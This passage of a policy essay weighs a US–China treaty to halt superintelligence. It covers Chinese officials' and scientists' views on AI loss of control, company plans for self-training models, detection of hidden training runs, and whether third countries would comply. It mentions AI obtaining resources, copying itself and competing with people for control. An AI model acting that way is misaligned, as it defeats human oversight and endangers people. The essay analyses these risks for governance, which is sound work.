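In a February 2026 essay that CBS News quoted, Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore called the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country speeds up for fear of the other. In such a game, a country gains by continuing after its rival stops, so a deal can last only with inspections and penalties. The game changes if both leaders accept Scher's argument that ASI would kill its makers too, because each country would then want to stop once it was confident that the other had. The amount of verification a treaty would need therefore depends partly on what Chinese leaders believe.

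Chinese officials have taken loss of control seriously for some time. In September 2024 a safety framework overseen by China's internet regulator warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. A version published a year later added that AI could make a sudden "leap" in intelligence, according to NDTV's *Explained*. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then linked loss of control to human survival. Xi warned of "loss of control" in June 2026.

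On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning about AI. According to jacquesthibs (2026) in the LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence*, the warning was that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

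The article may mean less than it seems to. It does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand its key phrase, *zhineng baofa*, as a looser "burst" of intelligence, which could describe a wave of new products as easily as a machine that rapidly improves itself.

Other Party publications have carried differing views of AI's risks. In a July 2026 commentary on *Qiushi*'s website about the Hugging Face break-in, Zhong Yan wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. But Zhong firmly rejected giving up the development of AI, and blamed the incident partly on America's market-led approach. A month earlier, Yang Jianlei wrote in *Hongqi Wengao*, another Party journal, that AI is a tool of production with no will of its own. Yang listed the panic about machines replacing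 people among the misconceptions that could lead to strategic errors.

Scientists are also divided. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told a forum there in July that AI had always posed a risk of replacing people and causing their extinction, the Chinese news site Guancha reported. *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, had published a dialogue with him on superintelligence in January, so his views are not taboo. The political economist Di Dongsheng, by contrast, treats superintelligence as an American obsession. In *China's AI Strategy*, he compared the American pursuit of it to a quest for divine enlightenment and praised China for concentrating on practical uses.

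Chinese companies may be moving away from Di's description. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, had said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that developers in China cared less than Americans about AI that improves itself. jacquesthibs reported that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improvement "a very plain idea". He had the impression that these companies had come to expect human-level AI but not superintelligence. A company with that expectation would see self-improvement as a way to catch up and have little reason to fear it.

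There is good evidence that Beijing worries about losing control of AI, but very little that it considers this a reason to stop. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that China's government has rejected calls to slow down because it sees them as an American attempt to assert dominance. If a Chinese regulator ordered Zhipu to halt a self-training project, or China officially proposed a limit on training, even one with a much higher cap than the MIRI draft's, that would show more conviction than another article.

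### Could a country cheat?

Miotti emphasises that large data centres are easy to find. He notes that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The images showed the building's progress but could not have shown what its chips would compute. Small research projects are not easy to find, and Miotti thinks an ASI project might become too small to monitor within a few years, which is why he wants a ban soon.

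Amodei's supporters see the chance of a hidden project as a reason to keep a lead as insurance. Opponents of any treaty can cite the same risk to argue that an honest country would lose to one that cheated.

An experiment could narrow the disagreement. One team would hide a forbidden training run inside a working data centre, and another would try to detect it with the tools a treaty would allow. If the inspectors usually succeeded, sceptics would have to rely on the argument that small projects could escape detection. If they repeatedly failed, the argument for keeping a lead, or for having no treaty, would be stronger.

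### Would excluded states comply?

Only a few countries besides the United States and China matter here. France, Britain, India, South Korea, Japan, Israel and the Gulf states have money, engineers or chips that could support a serious superintelligence project, whereas a country like Tonga could reject the treaty without affecting anyone's safety.

These countries would have good reasons to accept a halt. It would protect them from an ASI built by someone else, and most have no frontier developer to close down. But they would lose the chance to build ASI themselves, under rules that Washington and Beijing could change without them. India's refusal to join the NPT shows that a country can resist great-power pressure for decades when it feels threatened by its neighbours. A government that feared ASI would gain no security from having it, as it might from having a bomb, so compliance depends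 on what leaders in New Delhi and Paris believe about ASI as well as on what they are offered.

There is little direct evidence about how other countries would respond to a treaty started by the United States and China alone, because neither government has asked them. The two governments could find out by showing a draft to the ten or so most capable of these countries before signing it. If nearly all were willing to join, starting with two countries would be much less risky. If several refused because they had no vote, the easiest solution might be to give them one.
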